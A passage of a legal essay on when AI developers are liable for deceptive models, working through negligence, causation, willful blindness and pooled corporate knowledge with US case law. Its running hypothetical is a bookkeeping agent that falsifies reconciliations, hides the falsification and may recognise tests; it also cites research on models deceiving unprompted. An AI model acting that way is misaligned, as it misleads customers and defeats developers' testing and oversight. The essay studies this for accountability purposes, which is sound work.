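Passing 10,000 tests lowers the probability of the flaw only slightly, because an agent with the flaw would still pass them all about 90% of the time. A developer that should have put the chance at 40% before testing should have put it at about 38% afterwards, which is still above break-even. After 300,000 clean tests, it could have put the chance at about 3%. Both figures assume that the agent did not recognise the tests.

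OpenAI has used a defence of this kind. Adam Raine, a teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o, and his family sued. As Ramakrishnan recounts, the complaint alleges that OpenAI brought the model's launch forward to beat Google by a day, squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI said that it carried out "thorough testing, including state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health", and that GPT-4o passed. Both accounts come from the parties' pleadings and are not court findings.

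The case concerns a chatbot's alleged encouragement of suicide, not deception, but the defence would be the same. How much that defence helps depends on how likely the tests were to detect the problem in a model that had it. *Borel* requires enough testing for the danger, but "state-of-the-art" describes the quality of a test and is little evidence of whether enough testing was done. If the allegation about the schedule is true, OpenAI's plan would be awkward evidence, since it would show how much testing the company had once thought appropriate.

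Ramakrishnan searched and found no case in which an AI developer had answered a complaint about a model's dangerous behaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. He suspects the first argument would backfire, because a company that says it could not control a dangerous model has to explain why it released the model. A 2014 Pennsylvania decision he cites, *Lance v. Wyeth*, holds that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug with "actual or constructive knowledge" that the drug is too harmful for anyone to use.

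### How general a danger must the developer foresee?

The probability a developer should have assigned to the danger depends partly on how broadly a court describes it. Although every developer foresaw that AI models can deceive people, none foresaw that this agent would falsify reconciliations.

Most of the legal writing favours a fairly general description. Ramakrishnan calls the risk of fraud by AI agents "readily foreseeable", because researchers have already observed deceptive tendencies in tests of leading models. He cites a 2024 experiment in which a model playing a company's assistant deceived people without instructions or pressure to do so. In an article with van der Merwe and Anderljung, he imagines a user who tells a model to make money, after which the model hacks into bank accounts. Neither the user nor the developer predicted the hacking, but the three writers think it was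 arguably foreseeable and that the developer could be liable. Choi goes further and writes that even if a model's behaviour really was unpredictable, the developer probably remains responsible for releasing a volatile system without proper controls.

These arguments do not show that a developer was negligent. A well-known danger can still have a 2% chance of being present in a particular model, and the Hand formula depends on that probability. Ramakrishnan makes his point about foreseeability while arguing that developers should owe a duty of care, which comes before the question of whether a particular developer breached it. Nobody has published a base rate for bookkeeping agents that falsify records, so the experts would have to argue from other models and tasks.

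In *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026), Rane prefers a description closer to the particular model. She argues that people predict one another fairly well because they share biology and experience, but that those instincts mislead them about AI systems, which can sound human and behave quite differently. Users therefore cannot be expected to foresee the harm. Developers could foresee more of it if they put in the time and resources, but she thinks they currently have little incentive to. She would base responsibility on whether each party acted responsibly given what it knew of the particular system's tendencies. She also describes litigation over Tesla's Autopilot in which the jury was not persuaded by the company's argument that the driver should have been paying attention. The bookkeeping developer might fare no better arguing that its customers should have checked their own books.

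It seems right to describe the danger in terms of the model's tendencies, because a developer can test for those and act on the results. But this makes the standard circular, since what a developer could have foreseen depends on how hard it looked, and how hard it had to look depends on what it could have foreseen. Taking the inquiry in stages avoids most of the problem. The developer starts with the probability that published research supports and asks whether the least burdensome informative test is worth running. If it is, the developer runs it and asks again with the new estimate. Its constructive knowledge is whatever it would have learned by the time another test was no longer worth running.

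Courts may not be so methodical. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe foreseeability as "a somewhat nebulous and pliable concept" and say that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because making the defendant pay would seem unfair.

### When the victim loses only money

Foreseeing a loss does not always create a duty to prevent it. American negligence law mainly covers injury and property damage, and it usually gives no remedy for a purely financial loss unless the two sides had a contract or some other special relationship. The bookkeeping agent's customers may have a claim under their contract with the developer, but a bank that relied on a customer's falsified books when lending it money has no such contract.

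*Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 New York case that Ramakrishnan discusses, would be an obstacle for the bank. Accountants had carelessly prepared an audit report for a client, a lender relied on it and lost money, and the court rejected the lender's negligence claim. On the usual reading of the case, the developer of an agent that defrauds strangers would not be liable to them in negligence, however predictable the fraud was. Ramakrishnan thinks this result is plainly wrong. He proposes a duty to take care not to release agents whose behaviour would amount to fraud or another intentional wrong if a human did it. He rejects a broader duty to prevent financial loss, or even to prevent fraud in general, because it could cover someone who taught coding to a youth who later turned to online crime.

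He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners*, a 2023 decision of New York's highest court. An investment bank's employee had defrauded an outsider, and the court allowed the outsider's claim that the bank had supervised him carelessly. The majority stressed that the bank knew or should have known, from the employee's past behaviour, that he might commit fraud. If courts extended that reasoning to AI agents, a developer's earlier test results could help establish the duty as well as the breach. That would be a substantial extension, since the case was about a human employee, and a dissenting judge thought the traditional rule barred even that claim.

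### Would the missing check have prevented the loss?

A customer who proves that the developer tested too little must still prove that better testing would have prevented her loss. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, thinks many plaintiffs will fail to prove this. As Ramakrishnan summarises the argument, a plaintiff has to show that the extra test would have led the developer to withhold the model or add safeguards. That may be very hard, because nobody can trace the causes of a model's behaviour through its internal workings.

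The bookkeeping figures support his view for some kinds of omission. Suppose a court finds that the developer should have run another 10,000 tests before release. Those tests would probably have found nothing, since it would take about 70,000 to raise the chance of detection above one half. A plaintiff would have a stronger argument that the developer should have recomputed 300,000 real sessions, because that check would very probably have revealed the flaw. But it could have helped only customers whose records were falsified after the developer had time to respond.

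The $2 million check would have prevented half of the 2,400 incidents, so the chance that it would have spared any one customer her loss is exactly 50%, just short of "more likely than not". A court that applied that standard strictly could find that the developer had carelessly allowed $6 million of avoidable losses, yet award no damages.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rules on proof when they would otherwise defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. When a company fails to give a warning, for example, many courts let the case go to the jury on weak evidence that the injured person would have heeded it. By analogy, a court could presume that a developer that had found the flaw would have acted on it. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a 1998 case about a drug overdose, Judge Guido Calabresi went further. If an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident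 more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Courts can be still more generous to plaintiffs when the carelessness is serious. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain made no attempt to rescue a sailor who had gone overboard and whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. No one could show that a search would have saved him, but the appeals court required full damages.

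These precedents make Weil's conclusion look too pessimistic, but they give the plaintiff only a chance of persuading the jury. They could also lead to overpayment. If all 2,400 customers used Calabresi's rule and won, the developer would pay $12 million for a failure that caused $6 million of harm. Some courts avoid this in medical cases by awarding a share of the loss when a doctor's mistake reduced a patient's chance of recovery. A similar rule would give each bookkeeping customer $2,500.

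Software cases sometimes offer better evidence than asbestos or drowning cases could. If the developer still has the customer's ledger, her bank statement and the agent's record, an expert can run the omitted check on that session and see whether it flags the falsification. This would separate the 1,200 customers the check would have protected from the 1,200 it would not have. An expert can't do the same for a red-teaming exercise that never took place, because nobody can say which situations the testers would have tried. So, if the developer kept its records, Weil's objection is stronger against claims about testing before release than against claims about monitoring afterwards.

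## When does choosing not to look count as knowing?

A developer that skips a worthwhile test may be negligent. If it skips the test because it already suspects the answer and does not want it confirmed, a court may treat it as having known. This is called willful blindness, and it can satisfy laws that require knowledge rather than mere carelessness. But the requirements for willful blindness are strict, and a developer can avoid learning a good deal without meeting them.

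### From a hidden compartment to a deep fryer

A driver named Jewell crossed into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the rear seat. He testified that he did not know it was there. The jury could have believed him and still concluded that he knew about the compartment, had reason to think it held marijuana, and took care not to find out. Jewell argued that he was guilty only if he had positive knowledge of the marijuana. The trial judge disagreed, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction.

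In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), Judge Browning reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are not certain of. He also thought drug traffickers would exploit any other rule, because many couriers could truthfully testify that they had no positive knowledge of what they carried.

Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on the same court, dissented with three colleagues. He objected that the jury could convict Jewell without considering how likely Jewell thought it was that the car contained drugs. A child whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package in Mexico may decide to carry it home without looking inside, but he is innocent unless he thinks it probably contains drugs. Kennedy preferred section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*, which does not mention deliberate avoidance. Under that section, a person knows a fact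 if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, "unless he actually believes that it does not exist".

The US Supreme Court set two requirements for willful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). The defendant must actually believe it highly probable that a fact exists, and must take "deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact". Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had copied a French company's deep fryer for sale in America. It bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no US patent markings, and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. He missed the French company's patent. Pentalpha was liable only if it knew that the sales infringed a patent, and the Court held that willful blindness met that requirement.

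Pentalpha met both requirements. It had copied the fryer because the technology was advanced and valuable, which made a patent likely. The justices could think of no reason for hiding the copying from the lawyer except to create "plausible deniability".

The lower court had used a test that was easier to meet, deliberate indifference to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected it because a known risk may be far from highly probable, and an indifferent person may make no effort to avoid learning the truth. The stricter test therefore excludes people who are merely reckless, as well as negligent people, who may never have thought of the risk.

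Kennedy, by then a Supreme Court justice, dissented alone. "Willful blindness is not knowledge", he wrote, because someone can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false. He also doubted that willful blindness is always as blameworthy as knowledge. A lawyer who avoids learning that his client is lying on the witness stand may not be as bad as one who knowingly arranges the lie. Kennedy thought that legislatures should settle such questions, and that courts rarely need the doctrine because a jury can infer actual knowledge from the same evidence. A jury would find that harder with an AI developer, which may think deception very likely but remain unsure until it runs another test.

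His objection did not prevail. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), the Court had never before held that willful blindness could substitute for actual knowledge, and the ruling could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

### Can a failure to ask be a deliberate action?

The phrase "deliberate actions" suggests that a defendant has to do something, as Pentalpha did when it misled its lawyer by omission. Recent appeals court decisions require less, though none of those discussed here involved AI.

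Carrie Musselman, an Illinois chiropractor, billed the public health insurer Medicare for pain-relief devices that her staff stuck to patients' ears. She used a code for surgically implanted devices, which paid about $6,500 for a device that cost her $500 or less. Six employees questioned the code. She checked with the manufacturer, who referred her to a consultant he also employed, and the consultant approved it. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld her fraud conviction (Law.co, *United States v. Carrie Musselman*, 2026). The judges held that failing to ask natural and obvious questions can be a form of avoidance, particularly for someone with a heightened duty to inquire, such as a business owner who oversees the billing. Her inquiries were not a defense because they were obviously not going to produce real answers. She could have asked Medicare, or a billing expert with no stake in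 the device.

Failing to ask does not always count as knowing. In 2015 the same court overturned the drug-conspiracy conviction of Macias, a bus-company owner who had moved money to Mexico. Justia's *United States v. Macias* (2015) quotes the trial judge's instruction that a "strong suspicion" about the money could count as knowledge. According to the Chicago Daily Law Bulletin (2015), the instruction was an error because nothing showed that Macias had acted to avoid confirming his suspicions.

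The Fourth Circuit was also more forgiving in a civil case about a lender whose borrower, a Baltimore restaurateur, had defrauded a member of the Kuwaiti royal family of nearly $7.8 million. The lender had flagged him as a "high fraud risk", asked about the large transfers from Kuwait, obtained tax returns describing them as gifts, and telephoned his accountant. Before the last loan, its staff learned that the victim had sued him and had filed a notice that appeared to affect the house he was offering as security, but nobody showed that they had read her complaint. After a title insurer removed the notice from its report and the borrower's lawyer vouched that no lawsuit threatened repayment, the lender paid out $360,000.

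In *Alia Salem Al-Sabah v. World Business Lenders, LLC*, the trial judge found that the lender had been willfully blind to fraud and awarded the victim $469,990, plus $235,000 in punitive damages. Judge Agee (2025) reversed both awards for a unanimous court. He wrote that the lender might have discovered the fraud if it had investigated further, but that its failure to do so was negligence at most.

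The lender and Musselman both asked someone, so they differ mostly in whom they asked. Agee stressed that the lender had relied on independent professionals, though the accountant and the lawyer both worked for the borrower. The title insurer is a better example of an independent professional, since it would have had to pay if it was wrong. A developer resembles the lender if it gives an outside evaluator full access to a model and relies on a clean report, but it resembles Pentalpha if it withholds the one result the evaluator would need to know where to look.

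Two unpublished decisions from the summer of 2026 suggest that it doesn't take much evidence to put willful blindness before a jury. In *United States of America v. David A. Katz* (2026), the Ninth Circuit relied partly on a compliance officer's silence when a customer of eight years gave a different Social Security number. The court also had evidence that Katz had tipped off the customer about a tax investigation. In *United States of America versus Barrett Purvis* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit relied partly on the 32 seconds a borrower had taken to open and sign a government loan agreement, after leaving the application to a former colleague. Purvis had also repeatedly changed his story about where the money went. His case might count against an executive who approves a model's release without opening the red-team report. But in these two cases and Musselman's, the appeals courts decided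 only that jurors could consider willful blindness, not that they had to find it.

Courts also differ on motive. The Eleventh Circuit describes a defendant who avoids learning the facts to have a defence if prosecuted. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, does not require that motive, though it protects a defendant who actually believed the fact was untrue or was merely "negligent, careless, or foolish". A developer that avoided learning bad news only to protect a launch date, not to prepare a legal defence, would therefore have a better argument in Florida (Eleventh Circuit) than in California (Ninth Circuit).

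### Four ways for a developer to avoid finding out

Suppose the bookkeeping developer's head of safety thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent hides falsified records. A red-teamer then finds a reconciliation in which a wrong figure makes the accounts balance. It might be an ordinary error, but the head of safety judges that such a finding is 20 times as likely if the agent hides falsified records as if it doesn't. Her estimate should rise from 5% to about 51%. A second, independent and equally strong finding should raise it to about 95%.

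The Supreme Court put no number on "high probability", but it wrote that a willfully blind defendant can "almost be said to have actually known" the facts, so 51% probably isn't enough and 95% probably is. If she has seen both findings and believes what they imply, the first requirement is met, and the outcome depends on what she does next.

If she tells the red team to drop reconciliations and test the agent for offensive language instead, she has probably also met the second requirement. Testing continues, as Pentalpha's patent search did, but it can no longer reveal the flaw she expects. Her best defence would be an innocent reason for the change, for instance that a specialist team had taken over the reconciliations and was really examining them. Narrowing the tests before either finding would not be willful blindness, because she would not yet have believed the flaw highly probable.

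Deleting logs that nobody has read would probably qualify too, and so would switching off logging after the second finding, because logs are an obvious place to look for confirmation. Deleting logs that staff have already read is instead evidence that those staff knew. A long-standing rule that deletes logs after 30 days to protect customers' privacy is much easier to defend, at least until the findings arrive. Timing also mattered in the compliance officer's case, where the Ninth Circuit declined to hold the destruction of documents against the government. Katz had not argued that the government knew the documents were relevant to his case before they were destroyed.

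Telling staff not to write their findings down may not keep anyone ignorant. If the red-teamers report to an executive in a meeting instead, she has actual knowledge, and the instruction only makes that knowledge harder to prove. The instruction becomes willful blindness if it is meant to keep the findings from whoever decides on the release, but the company may still have to answer for what the red-teamers know. Musselman told one employee to "stay in [his] lane" and not discuss the billing code, and she threw away research that another had given her. The Seventh Circuit rested its decision on the questions she failed to ask, but a jury would be unlikely to overlook that remark or the discarded research.

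Declining an interpretability check is the least likely of the four to count as knowing. It is an omission, and the Seventh Circuit accepted in *Musselman* that defendants need not "leave no stone unturned". She might also honestly doubt that the check would settle anything. That doubt was reasonable in June 2026, when the probes that Cooney and colleagues tested did little better than guessing on lies instilled by training. It became harder to defend after Hollinsworth and colleagues published their results.

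Her position would be much weaker if the company had run the same check on every earlier model and skipped it only for this one. The *Musselman* opinion discusses a shipper of stolen vehicles who, a jury could have found, deliberately scrutinized certain containers less than the rest of his business. A developer that broke from its own routine just after two alarming findings would look similar. *Just Security* likewise says that a developer that suppresses internal warnings could face criminal liability, but that awareness of a general risk is unlikely to be enough.

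### When the developer thinks deception is possible but unlikely

Before the first finding, the head of safety put the chance of hidden deception at 5%. At that point she could have refused every further test, expressly to avoid bad news, without being willfully blind, because she did not believe deception was highly probable. The size of the possible loss is not part of the *Global-Tech* test, whereas under Hand's formula for negligence a large enough loss makes up for a small probability.

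The limit makes sense for willful blindness, a doctrine aimed at people who almost know. Someone who puts the chance of deception at 5% thinks the agent is 19 times as likely to be honest as deceptive. But a 5% chance may be far too high for a model that could do serious damage, and the doctrine does not cover it. The doctrine is also least likely to reach the developers that have looked least for deception. Two red-team findings raised the estimate from 5% to 95%, and a company with no red team would have stayed at 5%.

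Plaintiffs might try to overcome this by pointing to the size of the deployment. Even if the agent falsified a record in only 1 session in 10 million, 20 million sessions a month would produce an average of two falsified records and an 86% chance of at least one. A developer that understood those figures would think it highly probable that some deception was occurring. If that were enough, nearly every company with a widely used model would meet the first requirement.

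Courts have generally required something more specific. Agee wrote that the lender must have suspected this borrower's fraud in buying this house with the victim's money. Earlier suspicions of money laundering were not enough. In *Cox v. Sony*, a copyright case from March 2026, the US Supreme Court reversed a billion-dollar verdict against an internet provider. Justice Clarence Thomas, quoted by Mondaq, explained that a company is not liable just because it knows that its service "will be used by some to infringe copyrights". Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026) explains that liability there required the provider to intend the infringement, so *Cox* is only an analogy.

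The belief can, however, be about a pattern of conduct rather than a single transaction. Musselman's jurors could find that she had knowledge if she believed it highly probable that her practice was sending Medicare improper claims. They did not have to decide what she believed about each patient's bill. This is the closest parallel to a developer that believes its model tends to falsify records.

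It makes sense to match the belief to the fact that the law requires the developer to know. If a developer advertises that its agent never falsifies records, a single falsified record makes the claim untrue, so a belief that some exist is specific enough. If a customer alleges that the developer knew *her* books were false, that belief is far too general. If the allegation is that the developer knowingly sold a deceptive model, the belief should be about the model's tendency to deceive, which two falsified records in 20 million sessions would hardly establish.

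### How a company's doubts become evidence

Because the test depends on what the defendant actually believed, internal estimates and messages can decide a case. The leading recent authority is the US Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023), which concerned two pharmacy chains, SuperValu and Safeway. Government health programmes often capped what they paid for a drug at the pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. For years, the chains offered customers discounts but reported their higher retail prices. Whistleblowers sued under the False Claims Act, which penalizes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money. The whistleblowers had evidence that the companies believed the discounted prices were the usual ones and tried to hide those prices.

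The companies replied that the phrase was ambiguous and that a reasonable person could have read it their way. A lower court accepted this, but the justices unanimously rejected it. They held that the Act concerns what the companies themselves thought when they submitted the claims, not what a reasonable person might have thought or what the companies thought later. The justices did not find that the companies had broken the law, and sent the cases back for further proceedings.

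If a developer's safety staff had put the chance that the bookkeeping agent was deceptive at 80% and its executives agreed, it would not help the developer that outside experts could reasonably have put it at 5%. The rule can also protect a developer. If its executives sincerely believed the chance was 5%, a plaintiff could not prove knowledge by showing that a more careful company would have put it at 80%, though she might well prove negligence.

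Some recorded doubts are only weak evidence that a developer knew about deception. Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This shows that Anthropic was uncertain about its tests, not that it believed a particular model was deceptive. An estimate for a specific behaviour in a specific model would be much stronger evidence.

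### Where recklessness fills the gap

The False Claims Act also covers some developers that *Global-Tech* would not. Its definition of "knowingly" includes recklessness, which requires no deliberate avoidance, and deliberate ignorance, which the Supreme Court described as being aware of a *substantial* risk that a statement is false and intentionally avoiding confirmation. Neither requires a high probability, so a developer that billed a federal agency for accurate bookkeeping while privately putting the chance of hidden falsification at 5% might be liable if a court considered that risk substantial.

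The justices noted that these standards largely follow the common law of fraud, which focuses on whether a speaker honestly believed what he said. A developer with a 5% doubt therefore takes a risk if it flatly tells customers that its agent does not falsify records. It would be safer to say that 10,000 tests found no falsification and to explain how little that proves.

Recklessness also matters for punitive damages, in states that allow them for conscious disregard of other people's safety. The size of the loss and the cost of avoiding it are relevant again here. At a 5% chance of the flaw, the $2 million monitoring check would save an expected $300,000 a year, so declining it would not even be negligent. But recomputing 300,000 sessions would cost $50,000 and be worth about $190,000. A developer that worked this out and still refused would have consciously kept a risk that it could have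 investigated cheaply. Whether that deserves punishment is debatable when customers could lose only money, and some states' standards would rule out punitive damages. The argument for them would be much stronger if the same 5% doubt concerned an agent that managed hospital prescriptions.

Knoller's dog-attack case shows how much the lower standard can matter. According to Just Security, the trial judge ordered a new trial, reasoning that murder required her to know of a high probability of killing someone, but the California Supreme Court rejected that requirement.

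Two groups of developers cannot be held liable for recklessness. The first is developers covered by laws that require knowledge or willful blindness, such as the patent rule in *Global-Tech* and Maryland's rule on helping someone else commit fraud, which Agee applied to the lender. Under those laws, a developer that thinks there is a 5% chance its model is deceptive is not liable, however reckless it was. The second is developers that never considered whether their models might deceive anyone. They are at most negligent, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk.

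## Whose knowledge counts as the company's?

The bookkeeping developer's head of safety saw every finding. In a real company, red-teamers and security engineers see different findings, and the manager who approves the release may see none of them. A company is ordinarily deemed to know what its employees learn in the course of their jobs. That rule works well enough when one employee knows all the facts, but it is harder to apply when several employees each know some of them, or when the only record of the deception is a file that nobody has opened. Courts have faced similar problems in criminal procedure, because prosecutors often do not know everything the police know.

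### What prosecutors answer for

In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate the Constitution if they withhold important evidence that favours the accused, even in good faith. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the Court applied this rule to evidence that only the police have.

A Louisiana court had sentenced Curtis Kyles to death for shooting a woman outside a grocery store. Before the trial, prosecutors told his lawyer that there was "no exculpatory evidence of any nature". But one of their best witnesses had first told the police that the killer was of medium build and about 5 feet 4 or 5 inches tall. Kyles was thin and about 6 feet tall. The description fitted an informer known as Beanie, who had directed the police to Kyles and kept changing his story.

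Louisiana argued that the police had not shown the prosecutor some of this evidence until after the trial, but the US Supreme Court did not accept that as an excuse. It held that a prosecutor must find out about any evidence helpful to the defence that the police, or anyone else working on the government's side of the case, have. Prosecutors can set up procedures for collecting it, and only the prosecution can know what it has left out. If ignorance were an excuse, the police would in effect decide what the defence got to see.

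The point about procedures comes from *Giglio v. United States* (1972). A federal prosecutor promised a witness that he would not face charges if he testified. Another prosecutor, who did not know about the promise, tried the case, and the witness denied that there was one. The Court treated the promise as the government's, regardless of which prosecutor had made it.

Prosecutors also may not knowingly use false testimony or leave it uncorrected, under *Napue v. Illinois* (1959). *United States v. Agurs* (1976) describes the rule as covering perjury that the prosecution "knew or should have known" about. The US Supreme Court's *Glossip v. Oklahoma* (2025) shows how a court can infer such knowledge from paperwork. Justin Sneed had beaten a motel owner to death, and his testimony was the only direct evidence that Richard Glossip had put him up to it. Sneed told the jury that he had asked for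 a cold remedy in jail, had somehow been given lithium, and had never seen a psychiatrist. In fact, the jail's psychiatrist, Dr. Trombka, had prescribed the lithium for bipolar disorder.

Almost two decades later, Oklahoma disclosed a prosecutor's handwritten notes of an interview with Sneed, which mentioned lithium and a "Dr. Trumpet". The prosecution had almost certainly had access to Sneed's medical file too, and it knew that he had once given a different explanation, involving a pulled tooth. The majority concluded that the prosecution knew his testimony was false, and ordered a new trial. The vote was 5–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Glossip v. Oklahoma* (2025). Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the evidence left room for doubt and would have sent the case back for further proceedings. The majority treated access to the file as one piece of evidence that the prosecutors knew what it contained,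 but did not hold that access is the same as knowledge.

*Kyles* covers only evidence that someone on the team already has. The defence could have attacked the police's work for never treating Beanie as a suspect, but the state did not have to hand over whatever a better investigation would have found. Under the same rule, a developer would be deemed to know what its red team found, but not what it would have found by running more tests. Whether it should have run those tests would remain a question of reasonable care.

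US police officers can sometimes rely on evidence that only their colleagues know about. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), Kentucky officers stopped a man because an Ohio police department had circulated a flyer saying that he was wanted in a robbery investigation. The US Supreme Court upheld the stop because the Ohio police had good grounds for suspicion, even though the Kentucky officers did not know what evidence Ohio had. Courts disagree about whether officers can also combine pieces of information that they never shared with each other. The Fourth Circuit refused to allow this in *United States v. Massenburg* (2011), partly because officers might then search people without good grounds, hoping that a colleague's information would justify the search.

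### Do the reasons carry over to a developer?

The police rule is a poor model for liability. It lets an officer act quickly on a colleague's word, much as a release manager might withdraw a model on the safety team's instructions. It is little help in deciding whether the manager is to blame when the safety team tells her nothing.

*Kyles* is more useful, because the argument from control applies even more strongly to a developer. A prosecutor usually works with a police department that has its own chief and budget, whereas a developer hires its own safety, product and security staff, decides who reports to whom, and can refuse to release a model until all three groups have approved it. The argument from secrecy also applies, because customers can't read the developer's red-team reports, just as Kyles's lawyer couldn't read the police file.

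The rule for prosecutors can be so strict because it protects the fairness of trials, a concern that does not apply to AI developers. A prosecutor who breaks the rule innocently loses a conviction that the state should not have relied on, but nobody has to conclude that he was dishonest. A developer that a court finds knew its agent was falsifying records may face a fraud judgment and punitive damages. Ignoring good faith makes sense when the remedy is a new trial, but not when it is punishment.

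The criminal cases therefore support a duty to collect and correct information better than they support a finding of guilty knowledge. If a company advertises that its agent never falsifies records, and one of its red-teamers has a transcript of the agent doing so, it is reasonable to expect the company to withdraw the claim, even if the marketing department never heard about the transcript.

It is less clear when a developer should be deemed to know what outside evaluators know. A firm that the developer pays to test its AI agent is acting on the developer's behalf, so *Kyles* suggests that the developer must ask what the firm found. A contract that has the firm report only "pass" or "fail" would be a weak excuse for not knowing more, since the developer agreed to it. The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, works for a government, and an academic who tests the public version of a model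 works for neither the government nor the developer. But once the academic publishes, the developer is deemed to know her results under the expert standard in *Borel*.

A murder case also has a manageable file and a limited team, while a developer may have thousands of employees and a product that changes every few weeks. The Uniform Commercial Code, which most American states have adopted for sales and other commercial transactions, has a sensible rule for this. An organisation has notice of a fact once the fact would have reached the person handling the transaction if the organisation had followed reasonable routines for passing on significant information. If a red-teamer files a warning on Monday and a reasonable routine would get it to the release manager by Wednesday, the company would have notice on Wednesday, even if the warning was still in somebody's inbox. The Code does not govern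 most AI injury claims, but courts could borrow the rule.

### Adding up what different employees know

The red-teamer may know only part of the story, while other employees know the rest. *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) is the leading authority for combining their knowledge. A customer named McDonough repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash at a time, using several cheques. Federal law required the bank to report these withdrawals, but it did not, and a jury convicted it of 31 felonies.

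The trial judge told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that this would convict it merely for having poor internal communications. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, called the instruction "not only proper but necessary", because large companies divide information among departments.

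The instruction went further than the facts of the case seem to have required. According to a former teller, the branch's head teller knew that the withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately did not file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Pooled knowledge alone would not have convicted the bank, because the crime also required willfulness. The jurors had to find either that an employee had willfully failed to file or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties.

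In *USA v. Science Applications Intl* (2010), the D.C. Circuit rejected pooling knowledge under the False Claims Act. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) was advising the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive materials. It certified that it had no conflicts of interest, but it was also working with companies that had a stake in the recycling. A jury found that SAIC had made false claims, and trebled damages and penalties came to about $6.5 million.

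The appeals court threw out that award because the trial judge had told jurors to treat the employees' knowledge as "one collective pool of information". Under that instruction, the jury could have found that SAIC knowingly made false claims even if nobody there knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. That would have made SAIC liable for negligence, which the Act does not do. The same court, the D.C. Circuit, had already held in a 1996 case against Air France that several employees' careless acts could not be combined into a wrongful corporate intent. In a 2009 tobacco case, it doubted that a company's intent to defraud could be proved by comparing its public statements with everything its employees collectively knew.

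In *Collective Corporate Knowledge and the Federal False Claims Act*, Halabi (2016) argues that the D.C. Circuit misread the Act. The word "person" in federal statutes includes corporations, and he thinks that requiring one guilty employee turns the Act into a law about individuals. He would let the government rely on pooled knowledge and make the company prove that it made an honest mistake or was merely negligent.

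His account of how companies lose information is persuasive. When Ford was designing the Pinto, the manager in charge wanted a car that weighed less than 2,000 pounds and sold for about $2,000. He answered so many engineering questions by citing those two figures that his subordinates stopped asking and applied them on their own. A company run like that could make a dangerous choice without anyone senior thinking about it.

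Halabi's legal argument is weaker. He relies on a statement to Congress that a corporation would answer for "the collective knowledge of its employees", but the statement comes from a 1985 hearing on a separate bill. He also reads the D.C. Circuit as requiring at least one employee with a guilty state of mind, but the court said that if a contractor's structure kept it from learning the truth, a jury could find that the company had acted recklessly or in deliberate ignorance. A company that taught its engineers not to report problems would still risk liability.

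| What the staff know | *Bank of New England* | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| A red-teamer knows that the agent falsifies records | The company knows | The company knows |
| Three employees each know a part, and the company has sensible reporting lines | The company knows, if the parts add up | The company does not know |
| Three employees each know a part, and the company's structure kept them from comparing notes | The company knows, if the parts add up | A jury may find recklessness or deliberate ignorance |

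The difference between the two courts may matter less for model deception than it did for the bank. The bank's employees knew facets of a rule, and three certain facts can together establish a conclusion with certainty. A developer's employees are more likely to have uncertain clues. Suppose a red-teamer, a customer-support worker and a security engineer each notice one odd thing about the bookkeeping agent. Each oddity is five times as likely if the agent hides falsified records as if it doesn't, and the three are independent. If the initial chance of hidden falsification was 1%, each employee should now put it at about 5%. Someone who had heard all three reports should put it at about 56%.

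Even pooled, the whole company's knowledge would then amount only to a suspicion, which is not actual knowledge and is probably too weak for willful blindness. But 56% is well above the 33% at which the $2 million monitoring check becomes worth its cost. The customer's best argument would be that a reasonably careful developer would have assigned someone to read all three reports. She could make that argument in any court, without relying on *Bank of New England*.

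### Transcripts that nobody has read

Suppose that no employee noticed anything, but the developer stores a transcript of every session, 20 million a month, each with the customer's ledger, her bank statement and the agent's record. These transcripts contain everything needed to prove the 200 falsifications. *Bank of New England* would not help the customer, because that case adds up what employees know, and no employee knows about the falsifications.

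*Kyles* comes closer. One item the prosecution withheld was a printout of the licence numbers of cars parked at the store on the night of the murder. The printout helped the defence only because Kyles's car was not on it, which nobody could see without knowing his licence number. The US Supreme Court still listed it among the items the government knew about. So an organisation may have to answer for a record whose importance is clear only when someone compares it with another.

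A prosecutor can read the whole file in a murder case, but a person who spent one minute on each of the developer's transcripts would need more than 160 years of full-time work to get through a single month. It would be odd to say that the company knew what the transcripts contained just because it stored them. Ignoring them would also be odd, since a program can check 300,000 of them for $50,000. What the company is deemed to know should depend on how hard it would have been to get the answer from the transcripts.

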